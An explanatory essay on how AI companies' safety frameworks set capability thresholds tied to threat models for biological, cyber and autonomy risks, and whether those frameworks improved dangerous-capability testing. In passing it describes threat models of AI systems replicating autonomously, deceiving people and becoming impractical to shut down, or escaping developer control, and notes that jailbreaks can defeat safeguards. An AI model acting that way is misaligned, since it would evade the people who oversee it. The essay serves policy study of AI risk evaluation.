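# Capability thresholds and threat models: did AI safety frameworks improve the testing of dangerous capabilities?

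## What a capability threshold is and how it is tied to a threat model

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and how it responds to the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

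Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon needs protections that a weaker model does not. Each threshold should be based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources, and how AI would change its likelihood.

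Capability thresholds cover only a few dangers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a growing consensus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI that automates AI research. Some frameworks have also covered autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself to new computers, obtains resources and keeps itself running without human help.

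Supporters say the thresholds made evaluators design their tests around concrete harms. Critics say that such testing arose independently, or that the thresholds are too vague to guide the design of a test. Judging these claims requires knowing what a threshold contains and how a company goes from identifying a harm it fears to making a decision about a model.

### From harm to safeguard

The reasoning starts with a harm and moves to a threat model, a threshold, a proxy task, a test result, a verdict and finally a safeguard. People make choices at every step, and a bad early choice can undermine all the later steps.

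Companies first decide which harms are grave enough to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Before setting a threshold, OpenAI also requires a plausible causal pathway to the harm, an outcome that nobody could already bring about with older tools, and damage that is either immediate or irreversible. It must also be able to build or adopt a test that closely tracks the danger, so a harm may go without a threshold because nobody knows how to measure the relevant ability. OpenAI keeps autonomous replication on a separate list for research, partly because it considers the threat model too immature.

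Threat modelling came to AI from cybersecurity and national security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how AI might contribute to it, or start from what models can do and ask how people might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Analysts draw on expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of comparable technologies. A finished scenario specifies the tasks an attacker would have to carry out, the model abilities they would use, and the other tools they would need. An evaluator can build a test from these details, which is hard to do from a general worry that AI might help terrorists.

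The threshold then marks the point on the path where the model starts to make a difference. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets its "critical capability levels" at the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for those routes. For misuse by people, companies usually express the level as uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A threshold based on uplift therefore needs a baseline.

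Evaluators cannot test the harmful act itself, so they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed or growing a harmless microbe. This kind of test is called a dangerous capability evaluation, and it measures whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Google DeepMind concedes that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative.

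Developers need a pass mark to interpret a test score. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet new legal requirements, describes proxy tests for which OpenAI sets performance levels in advance. Reaching one of these levels is a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the ability it elicits in a single round of testing as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model. Google DeepMind addresses the same concern by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that a model does not cross a critical level unnoticed between two assessments.

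Going from score to verdict is less mechanical. A low score on a well-chosen test can help rule out a threshold, which means showing with enough confidence that the model is below it. A high score does not prove that the model is above the threshold, as OpenAI points out, because a model may do well on a proxy test and still be of little use for the real task. Companies therefore often say that they "cannot rule out" a threshold, which does not mean they have shown that the model is above it. OpenAI reached this verdict about Astra, a model it had not yet released, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic uses "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. People make the final decision, and OpenAI calls its determination a holistic judgment of all the evidence, including the opinions of outside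 experts.

If the company concludes that the model has reached the threshold, or may have, the framework prescribes safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and points out that the company must still judge whether the model is acceptable with the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind asks at this point for a safety case, a written argument that someone else can assess. The public sees the results mainly in the system card, the report a company publishes with a model. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it judges the overall risk by looking at capabilities, threat models and safeguards together.

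### Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, taken apart

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) has one threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and another for non-novel ones. The non-novel threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This threshold specifies an actor, a degree of help, an outcome and a severity.

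The actor is the clearest part. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so an evaluator knows roughly whom to recruit for a trial and can leave out experienced virologists. But the wording covers "individuals or groups" and gives no budget, headcount or time period. One chemistry graduate working alone poses a very different threat from twenty with a rented laboratory. For novel weapons, Anthropic does describe a team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

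The policy does not say how to measure the help a model gives, or how much help is significant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 attempts by such people would succeed without the model and 3 in 100 with it. The model has tripled the chance of success but raised it by only two percentage points. That increase may seem significant to someone who expects thousands of attempts, but not to someone who expects very few. Help could also mean that the work takes six months instead of three years, or that people who would once have given up now try. A test designer has to choose one of these quantities and set a pass mark for it.

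The baseline for measuring this help is just as unclear. A footnote to the row on novel weapons sets it as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023, but the row on non-novel weapons has no such note. The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that Anthropic was using a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, so the company may still intend that comparison. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that adds a great deal to what a graduate could do in 2023 may add almost nothing to what a competitor's model already offers. But if every company measures only the small amount its own model adds, the total risk can rise without any single model crossing the threshold, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

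The outcome requires an attacker to create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, so a trial of laboratory skills covers only part of the path. "Obtain" also includes routes with no laboratory work. A single threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, although they are made differently and a chemical agent cannot spread from person to person.

Severity is the most loosely defined of the four. Anthropic says in a footnote that "catastrophic risk" generally means the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and it declines to adopt a legal definition. For novel weapons it adds a benchmark of consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, but the non-novel row has no benchmark of its own. A nerve agent attack that killed two hundred people would probably not count by the footnote's examples, but the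 row uses the term "catastrophic damages", and a reader cannot be sure that the footnote applies to it.

So the sentence specifies what kind of person evaluators should consider and that the path ends with the weapon's use, but not what to measure or when to worry. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot at present give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. The later discussion of vagueness covers how this wording came about.

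The policy supplies none of the numbers for a test of this threshold, so an evaluator has to choose almost all of them herself. She might take "basic technical background" to mean recent biology graduates without specialist training. From the threat model she picks a step that she believes stops most amateurs, such as growing a virus in cell culture, and substitutes a harmless virus that takes similar skill to grow. She gives half of her volunteers the model and the other half only the internet, and decides beforehand that a doubling of the success rate will count as a warning. If the two groups do equally well, and the volunteers with the model were taught to use it well, she has some evidence that the model is below the threshold. If the group with the model does twice as well, she knows that the model helps with one step, and others at the company must judge how much it helps with the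 whole path.

The response to crossing the threshold is much more specific than the threshold itself. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) at least as robust as the first ones it deployed for this purpose. They also include access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security measures for the model itself. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, again without defining "significantly".

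### The same danger at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's corresponding threshold is called "High", and Google DeepMind's is called "CBRN uplift level 1". The three texts are vague in different places.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | "Novices": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Low to medium resourced actors |
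| Help | Significant | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Compared with | Not stated in this row | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Outcome | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Additional expected harm |
| Severity | Serious potential for catastrophic damages | Not in the threshold; the framework defines severe harm as thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe scale", without a figure |

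OpenAI sets the baseline at 2021, so an evaluator who takes it literally must keep the comparison group away from chatbots and from the AI answers that search engines now display. OpenAI's outcome is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers only creating the threat. The framework makes the link to a threat model explicit by stating the feared result next to the threshold: more likely and more frequent attacks by non-state actors using known agents.

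The severity is less settled than the table suggests. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the threshold almost word for word as "Tier 2", but under a definition of systemic risk that includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The two documents therefore tie nearly the same sentence about novices to very different levels of harm. The newer document also gives examples of what a Tier 2 model provides, such as information that is similar to a conversation with a subject expert, would be hard for a non-specialist to find, and leads to successful troubleshooting. Those examples are probably more useful to a test designer than the threshold itself.

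Google DeepMind defines its actor by resources, not education, so it is hard to tell whether the main concern is a poor expert or a rich beginner. The threshold's meaning depends mostly on the phrase "reference scenarios". The company says it has developed specific scenarios for each domain and that its "early warning evaluations" target them, but the framework does not include the scenarios. Outsiders can therefore see that the threshold is based on a threat model, but they cannot check whether a given test fits it. In April 2026 Google DeepMind also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The framework does not quantify either adjective, although the difference between them decides whether the company must write a safety case.

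### Compute, risk, capability and outcome

A threshold can describe something other than an ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds distinguishes four kinds, which differ in how easy they are to measure and how directly they relate to the harm.

Compute thresholds are based on how much computation was used to train a model. They are easy to check, and larger training runs have so far tended to produce more capable models. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms let developers build a risky model with less computation, and many large models have only harmless abilities. The Forum would use compute at most as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

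Risk thresholds, at the other extreme, limit the estimated risk itself, normally as a probability combined with a size of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A rule for AI might cap the yearly probability that a model contributes to an attack with a thousand deaths. Such a rule would address what people care about, but the risk is hard to estimate because AI lacks aviation's decades of accident data and well-understood failure modes. Somebody would also have to decide how much risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits.

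Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, or help someone do, that would be dangerous without safeguards. The Forum presents them as a compromise, because capability is more closely related to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk, and finds that they have become the most common kind of threshold. Their weakness is that the same ability may be more or less dangerous depending on who gets access to the model, what other equipment they have and how well society can respond.

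Outcome thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum associates with Meta, start with a list of intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. The developer then asks whether its model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. According to the Forum's 2025 report, Meta looks for outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, do not already make possible. A model that helps an attacker a great deal, but no more than a rival's model does, could therefore stay under such a threshold and still cross one that uses 2021 as its baseline.

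These kinds of threshold overlap in practice. Google DeepMind calls its biology threshold a capability level but defines it in terms of "expected harm", which is a measure of risk. Evaluators can measure uplift in a trial. To estimate expected harm, they also need to know how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die, which they can't learn by testing a model.

### When the frameworks appeared

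Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. Anthropic substantially revised its policy in October 2024 and rewrote it in February 2026. OpenAI published its second version in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026. By then California and the European Union had introduced requirements, which OpenAI addressed in a separate governance document in May 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would also revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of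 that framework dates from 2023.

### Two questions to keep apart

To show that the frameworks caused better test design, one would have to find evaluators who built a test, or built it differently, because a threshold required it. Good evidence would be a test that appeared after the threshold and matches the actor and outcome the threshold specifies, or an evaluator's own account of why they designed the test that way. Improvement in the tests since 2023 is not enough evidence by itself, because models became more capable over the same years and evaluators would have had reason to improve their tests anyway.

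How good the resulting tests are as measurements depends on whether the proxy task resembles the hard part of the real one, whether evaluators drew out the model's full ability, and whether a score could change a reasonable person's estimate of the danger. Who asked for the test, and why, doesn't affect its quality.

Whether a framework influenced a test is a separate question from whether the test works. A threshold may lead a company to run an expensive trial that ends in "cannot rule out", and a company may run an excellent test for reasons unrelated to any framework. A weak biology test may therefore still have been influenced by the threshold, and a company that traces a test back to its framework must still show that the test works.

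## The view that safety frameworks made evaluators start from the harm

Supporters of safety frameworks say that once a company has published a threshold, its evaluators have to start from a harm and work back to something they can measure. Without a threshold, a team can give a model some hard biology questions, report the score and leave others to decide whether it matters.

The argument goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR, then called ARC Evals, published on 26 September 2023. Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier. METR proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. According to METR, a good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluation procedures, the response if a model passes a limit, and accountability.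 To set limits, the developer has to name the "specific observations" about dangerous capabilities that would show it was unsafe to go on. Evaluators can look for such observations, so this requirement bears directly on test design.

METR's first worked example was about biological weapons. Some biologists had argued that language models might remove barriers that held back past weapons programmes. Someone with enough expertise could probably already build a dangerous weapon, so METR feared that a model would supply the expertise to people who lacked it, for instance by guiding them through laboratory protocols in detail. METR used this threat to decide what to test for and what protections a capable model would need. The developer would have to keep users from getting such help and prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

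For the other example, autonomous replication, METR described AI-driven computer worms that spread by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software, grow to millions of copies and become impractical to shut down. A developer worried about this would regularly test whether its model could replicate and adapt to unfamiliar problems.

METR expected the approach to appeal both to people who thought AI extremely dangerous and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found danger. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay defending the policies, calls this "evaluation-gated scaling". The approach depends on good tests, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building them. The science was very new, and a measure sensitive enough to catch early warning signs might also raise constant false alarms.

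### Karnofsky's three goals

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch the idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He looked back on the whole effort in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account he published the day the new version came out. He has a stake both in the idea's reputation and in showing that the old version needed replacing.

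Karnofsky gives three goals. The first was to create "forcing functions", since a company that has said a certain model is unsafe to train without certain protections will work hard to get them, if only to avoid embarrassment. The second was to try out practices that lawmakers could later adopt. The third was to build consensus and common knowledge about the risks. As part of this, he hoped the policies would increase efforts to tie dangerous capabilities to threat models, though he writes that many people were already interested in evaluating those capabilities. He never claimed that the policies would introduce the testing itself.

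On the first goal, Karnofsky counts Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, as a partial success. Anthropic's researchers prioritized filters called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because of pressure from the policy. The filters also needed cooperation from people with other priorities. Engineers had to build them into products and keep them cheap, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that served the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

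Karnofsky considers the effect on information security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and restrict how much data could leave its systems, which makes the weights harder to steal. But employees disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders, and the focus on weights may have drawn effort away from more routine security. For the most capable future models, people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without something like a long pause, and the urgency of the earlier work disappeared. He concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable.

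He also sees mixed results on the second goal. A requirement to have such a policy is a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but lawmakers have not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses.

Karnofsky reports some success on the third goal. As models did better on evaluations, developers acknowledged greater risk and invested more in safeguards instead of simply responding with new evaluations. Anthropic also published more about its risk assessments. Karnofsky worked on its 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards and found that writing everything down in one place showed where the argument was weakest. These are gains in openness and in the response to test results, but he gives no example of evaluators redesigning a test to fit a threat model, which he had hoped for.

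### From a published threshold to a test

The best argument that frameworks made evaluators start from the harm is based on what applying a threshold requires. Suppose a company sets a threshold for AI that could help unskilled people make biological weapons. When a new model is ready, an evaluator has to decide what would count as meeting that threshold. An ability to explain how viruses work is probably not enough, since textbooks do that. She needs a threat model that shows where unskilled people would get stuck. If they would fail at the laboratory bench, a multiple-choice exam would be of little use, and she would need a test that involves laboratory work or the problems that come up in it.

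Some frameworks describe a harm in enough detail to give the evaluator much of what she needs to design a test. METR's survey of company policies quotes a scenario from Meta in which small groups with limited skills can reliably carry out difficult laboratory procedures in biology. An evaluator can outline a trial from this scenario, and she knows that one lucky success by a volunteer is not enough, because the scenario requires reliability. If her managers had asked only whether the model was dangerous in biology, she might have written a quiz instead of planning a trial.

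Other companies assigned responsibility for this work. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, which an internal safety group must approve. Magic, which builds coding models, promised to develop detailed tests for its threat models, with expert advice, before deploying models at the frontier of coding ability.

A published threshold also attaches consequences to the test. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written when the policy was new, suggested that the policy's most notable feature was the promise to pause or delay models whenever their abilities outran the company's safety procedures. A result that could delay a product gets more scrutiny than one that will only appear in a research paper. Karnofsky, however, thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at the company knowing that leadership had publicly declared the goal, and much less from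 the threat of a pause. If he is right, that pressure could survive the policy's 2026 rewrite, which dropped the implied commitment to pause.

When test results have consequences, a company also has a reason to change an inconvenient test. A protocol from METR (2024) offers developers a set of tasks, ranging from those current models can complete to those that might indicate concerning levels of capability. METR recognised that developers would need to update both the tests and the thresholds and could game those updates, and it called for independent experts to scrutinise them.

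The thresholds may also have provided a use for tests that evaluators would have built anyway. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, says in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that his team has worked on what dangerous capability evaluations should be used for, and that a common answer is to set thresholds that trigger security requirements.

### Three test designs and their distance from the harm

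The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the Forum's member companies test models against capability thresholds. It distinguishes three test designs, which all rest on threat modelling but differ greatly in how closely they approximate the harm.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the company has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company judged safe to release, the company infers that the new one is safe too. The benchmarks might include LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about knowledge related to such weapons. This method takes little effort, but it is the least direct of the three, because benchmark scores relate only indirectly to the harm an attacker could do. The comparison is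 also only as good as the earlier assessment of the older model, and it becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small improvement in score could matter a lot. The threat model may give the company reason to test a model thoroughly despite mediocre scores, for example if the model gains a new way to guide people through laboratory work.

In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators test for a specific ability that experts believe most attackers lack. For example, developers have given models virology troubleshooting questions that include images and compared the answers with those of medical professionals. If a novice with the model still performs far below an expert, the developer can argue that the obstacle remains. This comes closer to the harm because someone has to identify where the attack would fail. But experts may choose the wrong obstacle. A model that is bad at inventing new biological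 threats may still be good at helping someone produce a known one. An attacker could also combine two models that fail at different points.

Threat simulation comes closest to a real attack, because people or models carry out a large part of the attack in a safe form. In biology, evaluators might compare how often novices complete a core sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model. In cybersecurity, they might see whether a model can find unknown flaws in test software and build a complete attack from them without human guidance. A simulation can overstate the risk, because volunteers receive a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a terrorist would have to find. A trial with few participants may also miss a real effect. These trials are so expensive that the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the general level of risk, rather than for every model.

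The Forum ties the choice between the designs to the thresholds. A comparison of scores can usually show that a model well behind the frontier is below the threshold. If the comparison is inconclusive, the company looks for a remaining bottleneck, and if it finds none, it may need a simulation. Companies often mix these steps or run them in parallel, but defenders of the frameworks can still point out that the test has to resemble the harm more closely the nearer a model seems to be to the threshold.

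The Forum describes what its members do, but not how they would have tested their models without frameworks. It says developers may run trials outside the schedule set by their frameworks to check whether their threat models are right. An evaluator can therefore start from a harm even when no threshold requires it.

### From one company's policy to law

By December 2025, nine of the twelve published policies in METR's survey had capability thresholds, while those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, so not every company that adopted a safety framework worked back from a catastrophe. METR also found that xAI and Magic relied more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks. A benchmark score makes a threshold clear, but according to the Forum it is the kind of evidence furthest from the harm.

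Governments then took up the idea. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require something companies already do, which plausibly explains why so much of the new regulation concerns published frameworks.

The European Union's Code of Practice goes furthest in connecting thresholds to threat models. The European Commission released it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest statement up to then of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company that signs the Code promises to develop scenarios in which the harm could occur and use them to model the risk, a process often called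 threat modelling, according to the Code's glossary. The company must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier above what the model can already do.

The Code even requires evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in the scenario could. If the scenario involves a well-equipped criminal group, a few simple prompts would not be enough. Tying the test to the scenario in this way is close to what defenders of the frameworks say a threshold should achieve. But the company decides how many scenarios are "appropriate" and how detailed they should be. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, since a threat model cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of.

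AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the tiers make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, which they might otherwise decide at their own discretion shortly before a release. METR's template for companies that follow the Code gives example wording for each risk's unacceptable tier, scenarios, evaluations and safeguards, so a company that fills it in has to list a test alongside the harm it concerns. The Code remains voluntary, although the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

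California requires much less. Its *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise its assessments and their results when it deploys a new model. The section does not require the thresholds to be measurable or the tests to resemble the harm. The law links the thresholds to concrete harms through its definition of catastrophic risk. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this definition includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, certain cyberattacks and serious crimes, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

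New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same words about thresholds. The main difference is that *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them, which may give regulators grounds to object to an empty description. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that this law also ties catastrophic risk to specific scenarios and relies more on transparency than on prescribed technical safeguards. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

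The laws are good evidence that the policies served as a testbed, which was Karnofsky's second goal. They are much weaker evidence that the policies improved testing, because a company could satisfy the wording of the American threshold clauses by accurately describing a poor test.

### Better safeguards or better measurement?

Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak filters is the best-documented case of a framework making a company do something it would otherwise have neglected. But filters are safeguards, and engineers can build excellent ones without knowing how much the unfiltered model would help a novice. The filters' success is also disputed. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, who admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours, estimated that about ten hours of work would get past the safeguards of almost any model, a small delay for anyone serious about building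 a weapon.

A defender can reply that the safeguards depended on measurement. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because, Karnofsky writes, it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. That case required tests of the model. If the policy made staff take the safeguards seriously, it presumably did the same for the tests they used to decide when the safeguards were due. The filters also had to target particular uses, so someone had to work out which kinds of help would matter to a person making a weapon.

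Anthropic's next step is stronger evidence for the view. With the protections already in place, it spent more than nine months trying to learn whether the risk was actually high, including by running a well-resourced randomised controlled trial. Controlled trials are among the most expensive tests available, and a company that only wanted to sell a filtered model had little commercial reason to pay for one. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic ran the trial to answer a question about the threshold that cheaper tests could not. But Karnofsky does not say that the policy was the reason, and scientific interest or pressure from governments could have led to the same trial.

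Karnofsky's own lesson about achievable targets weakens the reply. A policy can make a company pay for a better test, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it can't guarantee a clear result. Engineers can improve a filter by attacking it and seeing where it fails, but Anthropic had no comparable way to settle how much the model helped novices. After all that work, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks that METR's 2023 proposal overestimated how much capability evaluations would reveal. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the higher thresholds, where the opposite finding would have required Anthropic to slow down.

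## The view that testing for concrete harms came first

A simpler rival explanation is that researchers and security specialists were already testing models for particular harms, and companies later wrote this practice into their frameworks. Even Karnofsky accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that interest in such testing came before the frameworks. The two sides disagree about how much testing there was before September 2023, and how closely it was designed around particular harms.

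### From GPT-4 to the first frameworks

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month, more than a year before any company published a safety framework. According to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, and cybersecurity. OpenAI chose the fields based partly on risks already seen in language models and partly on how people were starting to use them. It admits that how it recruited experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

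In the threat model behind the weapons testing, a would-be weapon maker needs information as well as equipment and restricted materials that are hard to get. OpenAI therefore tested how much GPT-4 changed access to information. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to individuals and non-state groups without scientific training. The finding already included an actor, a kind of help and a baseline, as companies' thresholds later did. But the testers were experts who picked their own questions, so OpenAI learned little about how a novice would fare.

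Cybersecurity specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was bad at writing attacks that exploited them. METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could replicate autonomously, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 probably could not do so yet.

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, AI development and "self-proliferation", which is close to autonomous replication. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. They wanted tests to cover as many plausible threat models as possible, and developers to delay or pause training if the results were worrying. Some work was already under way, including METR's tests and a Google DeepMind game in which a model has to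 lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word, but they wrote that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted extreme risks. They urged developers to adopt internal policies for running such tests, reporting the results and responding to them, which is a fair description of a safety framework.

The clearest early example of testing that started from a specific harm is in biology. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, describes six months of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours on it. They first defined threat models: what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information in sequence, so one alarming answer is weak evidence of danger. The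 experts used a version of the model without its public monitoring and enforcement tools, and found that it occasionally gave expert-level answers. The project also produced quantitative tests. Anthropic thought the effect on a real attacker was probably small but growing quickly, and proposed repeatedly measuring how much faster a person could work towards harm with a model than with a search engine.

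In August, METR published its first public report on autonomous replication. *ARC Evals new report* described the work as a pilot study for the kind of evaluation that safe development would need.

The first safety framework followed on 19 September. In it, Anthropic (2023) described the biology tests it was developing as "a more systematized version" of its recent red-teaming. It also said it had already tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risk and, with ARC, for autonomy. By Anthropic's own account, then, its biology testing came before its framework.

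The policy did add things that the earlier work lacked. Anthropic promised to test its models every time their "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. For autonomy, a model would reach the threshold if it completed at least half of a set of tasks, with ten tries at each and a budget of roughly $1,000 a try. Anthropic set this threshold low to leave a safety margin. It gave no such numbers for biology, where staff would first define the threat models, then the abilities that would raise the risk too far, and finally the measurable signs of those abilities.

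OpenAI released its first framework in December 2023. On 31 January 2024 it published the results of a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to biological threats. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that half of each group had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4.

The research organisation RAND (2024) asked teams of researchers to play malign non-state actors and plan a biological attack. It randomly assigned some teams to use a language model and the internet, and others to use the internet alone. Experts then scored the plans. The models dated from the summer of 2023, before any framework existed.

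Google DeepMind published a paper on dangerous capability evaluations in March 2024 and its framework in May.

| Published | Test | Who ran or commissioned it | Reason given | Framework at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Expert testing of GPT-4 | OpenAI | To understand the model and the risks of deploying it | No |
| July 2023 | Biological red-teaming | Anthropic | To establish a baseline of risk and a repeatable method | No |
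| August 2023 | Pilot tests of autonomous replication | METR | To give early warning of dangerous capabilities | METR develops no frontier models |
| January 2024 | Trial of GPT-4 with 100 people | OpenAI | To develop better tests as part of its Preparedness Framework | Yes |
| Early 2024 | Attack-planning exercise | RAND | To learn whether models make a biological attack more feasible | RAND develops no frontier models |
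| March 2024 | Evaluations of Gemini models | Google DeepMind | To advance the science of such tests before stronger models arrive | No |

These dates show that tests built around a concrete harm existed before the frameworks. The frameworks may still have made this testing larger in scale, more regular and better designed.

### Researchers, governments and company policies

Most of the reasons in the table are research reasons. People wanted to know what the models could do, and this curiosity had been growing for some time. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* mentions that the company had given selected outside researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it sold the model. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In July 2023 an analyst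 at the national security think tank CNAS (2023) pointed to an experiment in which a system built on GPT-4 had planned and carried out chemical syntheses, some of them related to chemical weapons. Such a result gives specialists a reason to want tests even if no company policy requires them.

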